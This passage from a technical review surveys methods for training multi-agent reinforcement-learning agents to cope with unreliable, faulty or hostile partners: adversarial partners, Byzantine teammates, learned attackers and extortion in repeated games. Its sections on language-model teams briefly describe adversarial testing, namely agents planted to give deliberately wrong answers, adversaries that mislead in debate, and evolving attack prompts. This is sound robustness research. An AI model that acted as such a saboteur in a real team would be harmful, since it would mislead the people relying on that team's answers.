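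Suppose that in the stag hunt a partner means to hunt stag but hunts hare by mistake 10% of the time. Hunting stag with this partner earns 3.6 on average, and hunting hare earns 3. The adversary's best policy multiplies the probability of each partner action by exp(−τ · reward), where the reward is the agent's, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the imagined partner hunts hare 86% of the time. Hunting stag is then worth only 2.15, penalty included, so the agent hunts hare. It does so whenever τ is above about 0.5, even though the real partner hunts stag 90% of the time.

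### Why caution can mean more effort

In other games, an agent that worries about its partner works harder. Qu and colleagues give the example of two robots that push an object towards a target. If the target is at 1 and the robots push with forces a_1 and a_2, robot *i* earns

−½(a_1 + a_2 − 1)² − ½a_i²

The first term is shared and the second is the robot's own cost of effort. Each robot also gets an entropy bonus with weight ε, as in the quantal response model, so its force is random, with variance ε/2. Without this randomness the adversary could do nothing, because any departure from a perfectly predictable partner would carry an infinite penalty.

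The adversary makes the partner push too little, so each robot puts more weight on missing the target, by a factor of 1/(1 − τε/2). If both robots push with an average force of m, that concern balances the cost of effort when

(1 − 2m) / (1 − τε/2) = m, which gives m = 1 / (3 − τε/2)

The paper's main text has τε here instead of τε/2, but the formulas in its appendix lead to τε/2. The table leaves out the effect of the random variation, which depends on ε but not on τ.

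| τε | Average force of each robot | Shared reward | Own cost | Total for each robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.020 | −0.080 | −0.100 |
| 2 (limit) | 0.500 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

A robot that is not risk-averse pushes too little because it ignores the benefit to the other robot. At τε = 1, risk aversion doubles the weight on missing the target, which has the same effect as counting the shared reward once for each robot. The total reward is highest at this point. With more risk aversion, the penalty for the extra effort exceeds the gain, and at τε = 2 the adversary can do unlimited damage.

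Qu and colleagues prove a "free-lunch" theorem for games of this type, in which the shared reward is a concave quadratic function of the players' total effort and each player has a quadratic cost for its own effort. The theorem states that the expected shared reward always rises with τ, up to the point where the risk becomes infinite. It covers only the shared reward, and each player's total can still fall, as the last row of the table shows.

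Their other theorem concerns free-riding, in which one player leaves the work to the other. It covers two-player games with finitely many actions, where each player earns a symmetric shared reward minus a private cost. If the players' expected costs differ by δ, the equilibrium has free-riding of degree δ. For any δ above zero, no equilibrium has more free-riding than that once

τ > C / δ²

where C depends on the game and on ε.

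For example, suppose two players each earn 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. In one equilibrium, one player contributes nearly every time and the other hardly ever does. A risk-averse free rider starts contributing too, because its partner might stop and leave it with nothing. With ε = 0.2, solving the equilibrium conditions numerically shows that the free-riding equilibria disappear at a τ of about 0.8. The theorem's bound is much looser, ruling out a cost difference above 0.1 only when τ exceeds about 246.

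Less free-riding can reduce the average reward. In this example, a contributor and a free rider earn 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.8, while two contributors earn 0.6 each. The second contribution is wasted if the partner reliably contributes, but a contributor earns 0.6 with any partner, while two free riders earn nothing.

The theorem also does not establish how much the players contribute. The stag hunt meets its conditions if the shared reward is 7 when both hunt stag and 3 otherwise, and hunting stag costs 3. When both players hunt hare, their costs are equal and neither free-rides, but they do not cooperate either. *The Price Of Paranoia* likewise argues that risk aversion can destabilise cooperation, because it penalises the cooperative action for having a more variable reward than defection.

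The two kinds of game differ in how an agent should respond to a partner who does less. Imagining a worse partner leads to more effort in the robots' game, because one robot gains more by pushing harder if the other slackens. It leads to less effort in the stag hunt, because one hunter has no reason to continue if the other gives up on the stag.

### Training with one adversary per agent

With neural networks, finding the worst p at every step would take too much computation, so Qu and colleagues train a separate adversary for each agent. Their algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that changes a policy in small steps.

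With two agents, SRPO trains four policies. Agent 1 plays with adversary 1 and agent 2 plays with adversary 2, so the two agents never play with each other during training. Each agent learns to raise its own reward plus the entropy bonus. Adversary 1 learns to lower agent 1's reward, but it receives a penalty of 1/τ times the divergence between its own policy and agent 2's current policy. As agent 2 improves, this penalty pushes adversary 1 to play more like a better partner.

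*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, with enough risk aversion and randomness, no-regret learning in a game with twice the original number of players can find the equilibrium.

The penalty allows behaviour that M3DDPG would miss, because M3DDPG only changes each partner's action slightly. SRPO's adversary can switch from walking clockwise to walking anticlockwise if the real partner sometimes does so. It can also sabotage the task, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. At τ = 10, the adversary loses ln(1000)/10, or about 0.7 points, each time it takes an action that the real partner takes once in a thousand steps. Blocking a doorway for 100 steps would lose it around 70 points, but a single move that ruins the game could incur only a small penalty, so the penalty is better at preventing prolonged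 sabotage.

### How SRPO's agents performed

Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with independent PPO, in which each agent learns by PPO and treats the others as part of its environment. Both methods had the same amount of play in each task.

In their version of Overcooked, which has no plates or soup, two agents carry onions to a pot on a grid of 25 cells. They share 1 point for each onion picked up and 10 for each one delivered. Each agent loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision, so it gains if its partner does the walking. The researchers trained 30 pairs with each method and then tested agents from different pairs together.

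Independent PPO always produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and left most of the work to the other. When two of the idle agents played together, they got little done. SRPO's agents both worked, and they earned more reward than the PPO agents, both with their training partners and with unfamiliar ones. Their reward barely changed when they switched partners. Free-riding persisted at low values of τ and disappeared above a threshold, much as the theorem predicts for simpler games.

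In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner whose policy is fixed. SRPO's chasers earned slightly less than PPO's with the partners they had trained with, but they did better with unfamiliar partners and against an unfamiliar runner. Qu and colleagues attribute the robust chasers' lower reward with competent partners to the game's structure, since Tag does not meet the conditions of their theorem on shared reward.

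The Hanabi experiments used a small deck with three colours and three ranks, with teams of two or four. To limit the number of networks in the four-player game, the researchers trained one shared policy and one adversary, which took over a randomly chosen seat. SRPO's scores fell with unfamiliar partners, but less than independent PPO's did.

Risk aversion may not have caused the improvement in Hanabi, because the researchers set τ to 0.01, compared with 10 in the other two games. At that setting, the adversary is penalized by a full point for a divergence of only 0.01, and the highest possible score is 9. The adversary must therefore have been close to a copy of the real partner. An imperfect copy might help for the same reason that a noisy partner does, by exposing the agent to slightly unfamiliar play.

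The researchers also tried raising the entropy weight of independent PPO, the change that had worked for Forkel and Foerster in Hanabi. This did not make agents work reliably with new partners in Overcooked or Tag. A higher entropy weight makes an agent's actions more random, but it does not specifically train the agent to handle a partner who stops working.

SRPO was compared mainly with independent PPO, which was not designed for unfamiliar partners. It is unknown how SRPO compares with methods that were, such as Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE. The test partners were other trained agents, including free riders, but none had learned to attack the finished SRPO agent.

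### Language models that debate arithmetic

Qu and colleagues also applied SRPO to language models that work in pairs on school arithmetic problems. Each model first answers alone. In each of the next two rounds, it sees both models' previous answers and revises its own. The researchers trained four Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then paired models of different sizes that had been trained with the same method.

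A problem counted as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. By this measure, SRPO did better than independent PPO in all six pairings. The smallest relative gain was 2.8%, from 0.605 to 0.622, and the largest was 19.3%, from 0.711 to 0.848.

They also paired each model with a small Llama model not trained for the task, and measured only the trained model's accuracy. SRPO raised this accuracy by 1.8% to 14.5%. The researchers report no margins of error for any of these comparisons, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

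The models' accuracy before the debate was about the same under both methods, which suggests that SRPO changed how they responded to a partner rather than how well they could solve problems. During training, accuracy after the debate was slightly lower under SRPO, as expected when an adversary gives misleading answers.

Even after SRPO training, the smallest model depended heavily on its partner. When it was paired with the largest model, both reached the right answer on 87% of problems, but with the untrained Llama model it was right on only 41%. It probably adopted the largest model's answers, which works only if the partner is usually right.

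### Choosing the worst mixture of partners

SRPO's adversary changes how a partner behaves. In Villin and colleagues' method, which they call minimax-Bayes, the partners' behaviour is fixed and the adversary decides only how often each one appears. If β(σ) is the probability of meeting partner σ, the agent solves

max_π min_β Σ_σ β(σ) · V(π, σ)

Once an agent has finished training, the worst mixture of partners is the single worst partner every time, but mixing matters while the agent is still learning. In the ring-shaped kitchen, an adversary that always picked the single worst partner would send an anticlockwise cook as soon as the agent had learned to walk clockwise, then switch back to a clockwise cook once the agent had adapted. An adversary that can mix partners can settle on sending each kind of cook half the time, so the agent has to learn to deal with both.

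Choosing the mixture of partners also turns a cooperative game into a zero-sum one between the agent and whoever chooses the mixture. The minimax theorem then applies, and the solution guarantees the agent a minimum average reward with any mixture of the training partners.

This utility version has the familiar weakness that the adversary can put all its weight on a saboteur. Villin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent's choices make some difference with every partner in the set. They also give a regret version, which does not need the assumption because sabotage causes no regret:

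min_π max_β Σ_σ β(σ) · [ B(σ) − V(π, σ) ]

As before, B(σ) is what a best response earns with σ. The disadvantage of this version is that it requires training a best response for every partner.

In both versions, the algorithm starts with an even mixture of partners. It regularly measures the agent's reward with different partners, shifts probability towards those with whom the agent gets the lowest reward or has the highest regret, and trains the agent on the new mixture. In the cooking experiments, it picked a partner at random 5% of the time to keep these measurements up to date.

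Villin and colleagues also prove that an agent keeps most of its guarantee with new partners if they resemble the training ones. If every new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than d in total, the agent's worst reward falls by less than

d · T² · r_max / 2

where T is the number of steps and r_max is the largest reward in one step. The bound is weak even in short games. For three rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a top payoff of 5 and d = 0.5, it allows a drop of 11.25 points, though no player can earn more than 15.

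### What the utility version missed in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues tested their method in this three-round game. Each player earns 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The agent trained with nine simple partners, such as one that always defects and one that copies its partner's last move. The researchers then tested it with 512 slightly altered versions of those partners.

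| Training | Average with new partners | Worst with new partners | Highest regret with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility version | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Regret version | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Even mixture of partners | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The utility version had the best average and the best worst case, but its regret was more than twice that of the regret version. Its adversary mostly chose a partner that always defected, so the agent learned to defect and rarely practised with cooperators. The regret of 9 matches the result when two copies of such an agent meet, since each earns 3 by defecting when both could have earned 12 by cooperating. Villin and colleagues note that another policy could probably do as well in the worst case and much better with cooperative partners.

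### Cooking with Melting Pot partners

The main test of minimax-Bayes used a cooking game from Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with partners they did not meet in training. The game resembles Overcooked, but each cook sees only part of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues used two kitchens and trained each agent with ten partners for 40 million steps.

The researchers gave each partner a different attitude to risk and to the other cook's reward. The most generous partner valued 1 point for the other cook at 1.2 points of its own, and the most spiteful valued it at −0.2 points. They trained ten other partners in the same way and used them only for testing.

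| Training | Average with their own test partners | Worst with their own test partners | Average in Melting Pot scenarios | Worst in Melting Pot scenarios | Highest regret in Melting Pot scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility version | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Regret version | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Even mixture of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
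| Past copies of the agent | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 | 294.8 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

Both versions did better than training with an even mixture of the same partners. The utility version did best overall, and in the Melting Pot scenarios it had lower regret than the version designed to reduce regret. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best responses were too rough for the regret version to work well. The utility version also faced no saboteurs here, because all the partners had learned to cook.

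Part of the advantage seems to come from faster learning. When each training partner appeared equally often, the utility version averaged 266.9, while the agent trained on that even mixture averaged only 209.7. With enough training, the second agent should have had the higher average, since it was trained to maximise that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture acted as a curriculum. It kept returning the agent to partners it had not yet learned to work with, whereas the agent trained on the even mixture scored almost zero with at least one partner in one kitchen.

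These results suggest that making an agent robust does little to hurt its performance with competent cooks, at least while the agent is still learning. But the researchers ran each method only three times and did not separately report how two copies of the finished agent cooked together.

### Limiting what partners sacrifice

An adversary's limit can also depend on the partners' own interests. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, train an agent they call the principal, such as a government that sets taxes for people who then decide how much to work. The principal assumes that the others will respond in the way that is worst for it, as long as none of them gives up too much reward. If s is the permitted sacrifice, the objective is

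max_π min_{σ ∈ E_s(π)} V(π, σ)

where σ is now the joint behaviour of all the other agents. The set E_s(π) contains every joint behaviour in which no agent could gain more than s by switching to a single fixed action. These are approximate coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents may coordinate using shared information. Zhao and colleagues' test of rationality is therefore about stability among the other agents.

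In Damer and Gini's version of rock-paper-scissors, the spiteful opponent gave up 1 point to hurt the agent. With a limit of s = 1, the worst case would include that opponent, but with s = 0.5 it would not. Zhao and colleagues show that a large enough s also covers agents whose goals differ slightly from what the principal expected, agents that do not fully maximise their reward, and agents that take long-term effects into account.

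Finding the worst equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a class of "smooth" games, which includes some models of traffic congestion, an algorithm can find an approximation in reasonable time. For larger problems they use a simpler method, in which each of the other agents learns to maximise

(λ_i · u_i − u_0) / (1 + λ_i)

Here u_i is the agent's own reward, u_0 is the principal's, and λ_i is the weight the agent gives to its own reward. When λ_i is large, the agent mostly tries to maximize its own reward, and when λ_i is zero, it only tries to minimize the principal's. The method adjusts λ_i during training to keep the amount of its own reward that the agent sacrifices near the limit.

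Zhao and colleagues tested this first in a repeated game with a principal and three other players, each with seven actions. With ordinary players, a principal trained with a limit of 50 averaged 221 points, compared with 104 for one trained by standard multi-agent reinforcement learning. With players who counted every point the principal earned as a loss of their own, the averages were −53 and −232. Robust training seems to have helped with both kinds of player, but the results varied widely between runs, and the researchers kept only the better half of 20 runs for each method.

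Their larger experiment simulated an economy in which people gather resources, trade and pay taxes. The principal sets tax rates to maximise welfare, measured as equality multiplied by total production. In the table, only the ordinary taxpayers had the same risk aversion and randomness as those in training.

| Tax policy | Ordinary taxpayers | Less risk-averse | More risk-averse | Much more random |
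|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 162 | 112 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 189 | 127 |
| Standard learning | 386 | 628 | 123 | 129 |
| Robust learning | 375 | 646 | 164 | 131 |

The robust policy scored about 3% lower than standard learning with ordinary taxpayers, a difference close to the margin of error, and a third higher with more risk-averse taxpayers. Zhao and colleagues highlight a welfare improvement of up to 15%, which matches the gap between the robust policy and no taxes.

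They also conclude that the robust policy matched or beat all the alternatives on every type of taxpayer, but in their own results it scored 164 with more risk-averse taxpayers, well below the Saez formula's 189. That formula estimates the best tax rates from economic theory and requires no adversarial training.

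## Preparing a team for a faulty or hostile member

In a two-player kitchen, the ego agent can learn nothing from a saboteur that ruins the task, but in a larger team the loyal members can often finish the job without a member that has failed. A robot in a swarm may break down, or an intruder may take control of it, and the other robots then need a way to carry on. Engineers call this a Byzantine failure, meaning that one component may do anything and the others have not identified which one.

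### Hidden types and beliefs

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a hidden type at the start of an episode. A loyal agent follows the team's policy π, while a hostile agent tries to minimise the team's reward by following a different policy, σ. At most one agent is hostile, and types stay fixed during the episode.

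Unlike M3DDPG, which treats every other agent as hostile, a team could weigh each possible assignment of types, θ, by its probability before the episode began:

max_π Σ_θ p(θ) · min_σ V_θ(π, σ)

Here V_θ is the team's reward when the types are θ. Li and colleagues replace p(θ) with the agent's belief p(θ | H), the probability of θ given H, everything the agent has observed so far. This belief changes as teammates reveal their types.

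One of their test games shows why this helps. Two players choose actions for 100 rounds. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in another by choosing different ones. Suppose for simplicity that they always need to match, that each match earns 1 point, and that loyal players have agreed to press the left button. In training, half the episodes have no hostile player, and each player is hostile in a quarter of all episodes. A loyal player should therefore start by assuming a one-in-three chance that its partner is hostile.

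| Policy | With a loyal partner | With the worst hostile partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Toss a coin every round | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Press left until the first mismatch, then toss a coin | 100 | 49.5 | 83.2 |

Tossing a coin is the maximin policy here, as it was in the ring-shaped kitchen. The third policy gives up nothing with a loyal partner. A hostile partner can't defeat it by cooperating at first, because each cooperative round earns the team a full point and the eventual betrayal ruins only one round. If a single betrayal were disastrous, a hostile partner would do better to wait before betraying the team.

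If loyal partners also make mistakes, one mismatch is not enough evidence that a partner is hostile. Suppose a loyal partner fails to match in 5% of rounds and a hostile one in 50%. Each mismatch multiplies the odds of hostility by ten, so the estimated probability of hostility rises from one third to 83% after one mismatch and to 98% after a second. Each successful round roughly halves the odds.

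Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a policy that uses beliefs does at least as well against the worst adversary as one that uses only the starting probabilities. The proof relies on the belief converging to the true types, so the guarantee doesn't cover the early part of an episode, when a StarCraft battle may already be lost.

To compute exact beliefs about the types, an agent would need to know how every teammate behaves in every situation, so the researchers instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory, to predict the types from what one agent has observed. The true types are available during training and can be used to correct the network's predictions. The team and the adversary learn at the same time, and the proof that training converges assumes that the adversary learns much faster than the team. Giving the adversary a higher learning rate made training unstable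 in the matching game, so the researchers updated the adversary five or ten times for each team update.

### How the team handled a hostile member

The method, EIR-MAPPO, builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. Li and colleagues tested it in the matching game, in Level-Based Foraging with four agents, and in a StarCraft battle of four marines against three enemies, which becomes three against three if one marine is hostile.

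The researchers froze each trained team and then trained a new adversary to take over each member in turn, the same kind of test that KataGo failed. Under attack, teams trained with the new method earned close to the maximum possible, which in the matching game is 50 points, the same as choosing by coin toss. They did as well as teams trained with a version of the method that was told each member's true type. With no hostile member, they earned about as much as teams trained with ordinary MAPPO.

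The researchers also tested the method with members that acted at random, members with corrupted observations, and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over all these attacks, it outperformed the baselines by about 6% in the first two games and 25% in StarCraft. It coped with corrupted observations although it had never trained with them, presumably because a member that sees the wrong things takes the wrong actions. However, RMAAC, a method designed for corrupted observations, failed when a member's actions were hostile.

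StarCraft doesn't let a marine fire at its own side, but recordings of the battles show how a hostile marine can still do damage. In teams trained with M3DDPG, it walked away and drew two others after it, leaving one marine to face three enemies. In a team trained only on the starting probabilities, it moved forward as if to help. Two half-healthy marines retreated behind it, and the enemy killed a weaker one they had left exposed. The team that used beliefs kept its fire on one enemy at a time, and a healthy marine shielded the injured ones.

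The tests did not include physical obstruction. The researchers switched off collisions in the foraging game because a hostile agent could otherwise block the others permanently. The results therefore give little evidence of how a team would cope with a warehouse robot that blocks a doorway.

It is also unclear how much the explicit belief contributed. According to the published settings, the networks that choose actions have no memory in any of the MAPPO-based methods, but the new method gets memory from its belief network. A team with memory, trained on the same mixture of loyal and hostile members, might have learned to recognise a traitor without being trained to predict which member it was. Fictitious Co-Play's ego agent adapted to its partners in roughly this way.

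### Evolving a varied set of attackers

A member may also cooperate most of the time and fail only at certain moments. In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present ROMANCE, a method in which an attacker can force a limited number of wrong actions per episode, between four and eight in their main tests. They expected that an attacker with no limit would leave the team no chance of success.

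The attacker decides whom to attack and when. The forced action is always the one that the victim's own network rates worst. Because the attacker has few attacks, it could easily waste them all at the start, so its training includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy that rarely attacks. The chance of attacking member *i* in state *s* is then proportional to

p_ref(i) · exp(Q(s, i) / λ)

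where Q is the attacker's expected reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy waits with probability 0.9 and attacks each of five members with probability 0.02. An attack on one particular member becomes as likely as waiting only when it is worth about 3.8λ more, since 0.9/0.02 is 45 and ln 45 is about 3.8.

To avoid overfitting the team to one attacker, ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers and repeats four steps:

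1. It selects several attackers from the archive, favouring those that hurt the team most.
2. It trains them further to lower the team's reward and to choose different victims and moments from one another.
3. It adds each new attacker to the archive if it differs enough from the most similar one there. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the oldest attacker goes.
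4. It trains the team against the selected attackers.

The team learns with QMIX, a method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and another network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on six StarCraft maps, training each team five times. They compared it with ordinary QMIX and with training against random attacks, one learned attacker (RARL), or a population of learned attackers that each appeared equally often (RAP). The table shows win rates averaged over the six maps.

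| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| One learned attacker | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Population of attackers | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

Training with random attacks barely improved results against random attacks in testing, but it helped considerably against the evolved attackers. Each step towards more varied learned attackers helped further. The last column somewhat favours ROMANCE, because its own procedure produced the evolved attackers.

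The team's behaviour changed too. In one battle, an attack lured a soldier away from the group. The ordinary team continued its assault, while the ROMANCE team fell back and waited for the soldier to rejoin. When an attack kept the ROMANCE team's medic from healing, its healthy soldiers moved in front of the dying ones.

Protection weakened when the attacker was allowed more attacks than in training. On one map, where the training limit was eight, the ROMANCE team won 82% of battles at eight attacks, 67% at ten and 42% at fourteen. The ordinary team won 27%, 12% and 3%. A designer who underestimates how often a member will fail therefore still gets some protection, though less.

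### Attacks that spread to the helpers

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets one team member and then, usually over the next three steps, the members that come to its aid.

The attack uses the team's own value estimates to find the helpers. It measures how much the first strike lowers the team's expected reward, then calculates how one learning step aimed at recovering that loss would change each member's preferences among its actions. The members whose preferences would change most are the likely helpers. Striking them did more damage than striking the nearest members.

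A transformer network also helps decide when the attack begins. It predicts the next 20 steps of the battle and estimates how much the team would lose if the attack began at each of them. The attack is more likely to start at steps where the estimated loss is larger, but the choice remains partly random. Teams became less robust when attacks always came at the worst moment or were spread almost evenly over time. The researchers also pick the first victim at random. Picking the most valuable member sometimes caused more damage, but teams that trained with varied victims coped better.

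The defence, WALL, trains a team with QMIX while these attacks occur. Every team in the comparison began as an ordinary QMIX team trained for a million steps, and then trained for three million more. The table again shows average win rates over six StarCraft maps and five runs.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
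| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| One learned attacker | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Population of attackers | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The ROMANCE teams trained against varied attackers that strike one member at a time, which did not prepare them for several members failing together. They did slightly worse against the Wolfpack attack than teams trained with random attacks. On a map with eight marines, ROMANCE won 29% of battles, compared with 84% for WALL.

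WALL's score in the last column is the least surprising, since it had trained against that kind of attack. Its scores in the middle columns are better evidence, because it beat teams that had trained on those very attacks. Practice with the harder problem evidently carried over to the easier ones, but the team learned less well when the attack struck four helpers instead of three on the eight-marine map.

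The evolved attackers were much weaker here than in Yuan and colleagues' tests, where ordinary QMIX won only 32% of battles on the same six maps. Win rates can therefore be compared within each study but not between them. Lee and colleagues also used attackers from separate training runs, and nobody trained a new attacker specifically to defeat the finished WALL teams. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both ROMANCE and WALL as baselines.

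Both studies also assume that the victim recovers. Waiting for a lost soldier to return is sensible if an attack lasts a few steps, but it could be fatal if the soldier has changed sides for good. Li and colleagues trained agents to deal with a permanent traitor, but no experiment in these studies tested a ROMANCE or WALL team against one.

### What robustness cost when nobody was hostile

Training against a single learned attacker lowered the average win rate without attacks by 8 points in Yuan and colleagues' study and by 6 in Lee and colleagues'. The loss was uneven across runs. On one map in the later study, the win rate averaged 84% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Four runs at 99% and one at 24% would give almost the same figures, so the typical team may have lost nothing while an occasional one failed to learn.

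Training with ROMANCE had little overall effect on performance without attacks. In the original study, it did significantly worse than ordinary QMIX on one map, significantly better on another, and about the same on the other four. The largest drop was about 4 points and the largest gain about 5. Lee and colleagues measured a small average loss, from 98.7% to 97.0%, while WALL did no worse than ordinary QMIX.

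Several features of these experiments limited how much the training hurt performance in ordinary play. The attackers could spoil only a few actions per battle, so the team still got plenty of practice at normal play. Covering an injured teammate is also useful when the enemy alone caused the injury. In Li and colleagues' study, half the training episodes had no hostile member, and the researchers saved a new version of the team only if it had become more robust without losing reward in ordinary play. That is a reasonable way to choose a team for use, but it means the small loss in performance is partly a result of the selection.

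Win rates near 99% also don't reveal small losses of skill, because a team that used to win with four survivors and now wins with one has the same score. The loyal members in all these tests had trained together. None of the three studies tested a competent stranger with different habits, but a belief network that has seen only learned adversaries and its own teammates might classify such a stranger as hostile, and the team would then lose a good partner.

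### Teams of language models

The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes ROMANCE as an early example of attackers and defenders that evolve together, and lists later work that applies the idea to language models. One such method, Evo-MARL, uses reinforcement learning to train a team of models against an evolving population of attack prompts. A team that learns to reject malicious prompts may still trust a teammate that gives wrong answers.

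The arithmetic debates described earlier came closer to the case of a hostile member because each model trained with an adversary, though a restrained one.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide which models in a team communicate. In one test, the researchers replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The team's accuracy fell from 92.86% to 90.00%, compared with drops of 8.57 points for a debate method and 10 points for two other ways of organising a team. The researchers suggest that the learned policy limits the damage by choosing communication links that give an unreliable agent less influence.

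They credit this resilience to the same training objective that improves the team's ordinary accuracy, so robustness seems to have required nothing extra in this case. The evidence is slight, however. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/70, which suggests a test of only 70 questions. If so, this team gave two fewer correct answers with the hostile agent present, and the other teams gave six or seven fewer.

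## Games of mixed motives: defectors, exploiters and spite

In a mixed-motive game, agents might gain by copying a hostile partner, whereas loyal members of a team with a shared goal gain nothing by doing so. An agent has to avoid being exploited while staying able to cooperate, and its response to a bad partner affects that partner's incentives.

In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators earn 1 each per round and two defectors earn nothing. A lone defector earns 2, and the other player loses 1. The tit-for-tat policy cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. The table shows what each policy on the left earns over 100 rounds.

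| Policy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Always defect | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | −1 | 100 |

An agent trained only with defectors would learn to defect and then earn 2 points instead of 100 with a tit-for-tat partner. The cautious hunter in the stag hunt gave up only a quarter of its reward with good partners.

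Regret is an awkward measure here. Tit-for-tat has a regret of 100 with the partner that always cooperates because it does not exploit that partner, but many designers would not want it to.

An agent gains from cooperating only if its partner reciprocates strongly enough. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and q after the agent defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 in the current round and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(p − q). Except in the last round, the agent therefore does better by cooperating when p − q is above 1/2.

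### From recognising partners to extorting them

Ordinary reinforcement learners that train only with each other usually end up defecting in this game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got them to cooperate by changing their training partners. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed policy. The fixed policy had one probability of cooperating in the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out during the 100 rounds.

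The researchers used two learning algorithms, both using networks with memory. One was a standard method called A2C. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict how the game will continue. The agent simulates the next 15 rounds for each possible action and shifts its choice towards the action with the better simulated result. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with one another.

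To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process one step at a time. They first trained an agent only with partners that followed fixed policies. It learned to identify its partner within an episode and switch to a best response. Its network weights did not change during play, so it adapted using only its memory of the game so far.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Suppose an extorter never cooperates after a defection and cooperates 60% of the time after a cooperation. Since 0.6 is above 1/2, the partner's best response is to cooperate every time. It then earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, while the extorter earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A partner that has learned to look for the best response accepts this, because defecting would earn it nothing. In the experiment, the extorter earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25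 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during an episode, and training then reinforced the change. The PPI pairs reached cooperation. The A2C pairs moved towards it at first, but some later returned to mutual defection.

When the training pool contains both learners and fixed policies, the fixed policies give each learner a reason to adapt, and adapting makes it worth extorting. The learners then extort each other, which leads them away from defection.

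The extortion step also shows a limit of the remedy. An agent trained only with randomly generated partners responded well to partners of that kind, but a new partner learned to exploit it.

### Two changes that led back to defection

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by removing parts of the set-up. In one version, they told the agent at the start of each episode who its partner was, giving it either the fixed policy's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. The agent no longer had to infer anything from its partner's moves, and the learners ended in mutual defection. The learners also ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed policies and paired agents only with other learners. For PPI, this second version also changed the games used to pretrain the network, which could have affected the result. A2C had no such pretraining and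 gave the same result.

Most of the fixed policies are irrational in the ordinary sense, because they follow their probabilities whatever they earn, and randomising is a best response only if cooperation and defection have equal payoffs. The payoffs would be equal against a partner with p − q of exactly 1/2, and every policy is a best response to such a partner, so the formal definition, read literally, excludes no policy. The same loophole appeared with the blocked plates in the kitchen.

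Nothing selected these policies for harming the agent, so they are neither adversarial nor spiteful. They are more like the untrained cooks in Fictitious Co-Play. Some also reciprocate by chance. If each policy reacted only to the agent's last move, p − q would be above 1/2 for one in eight. The agents mostly defected with partners that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

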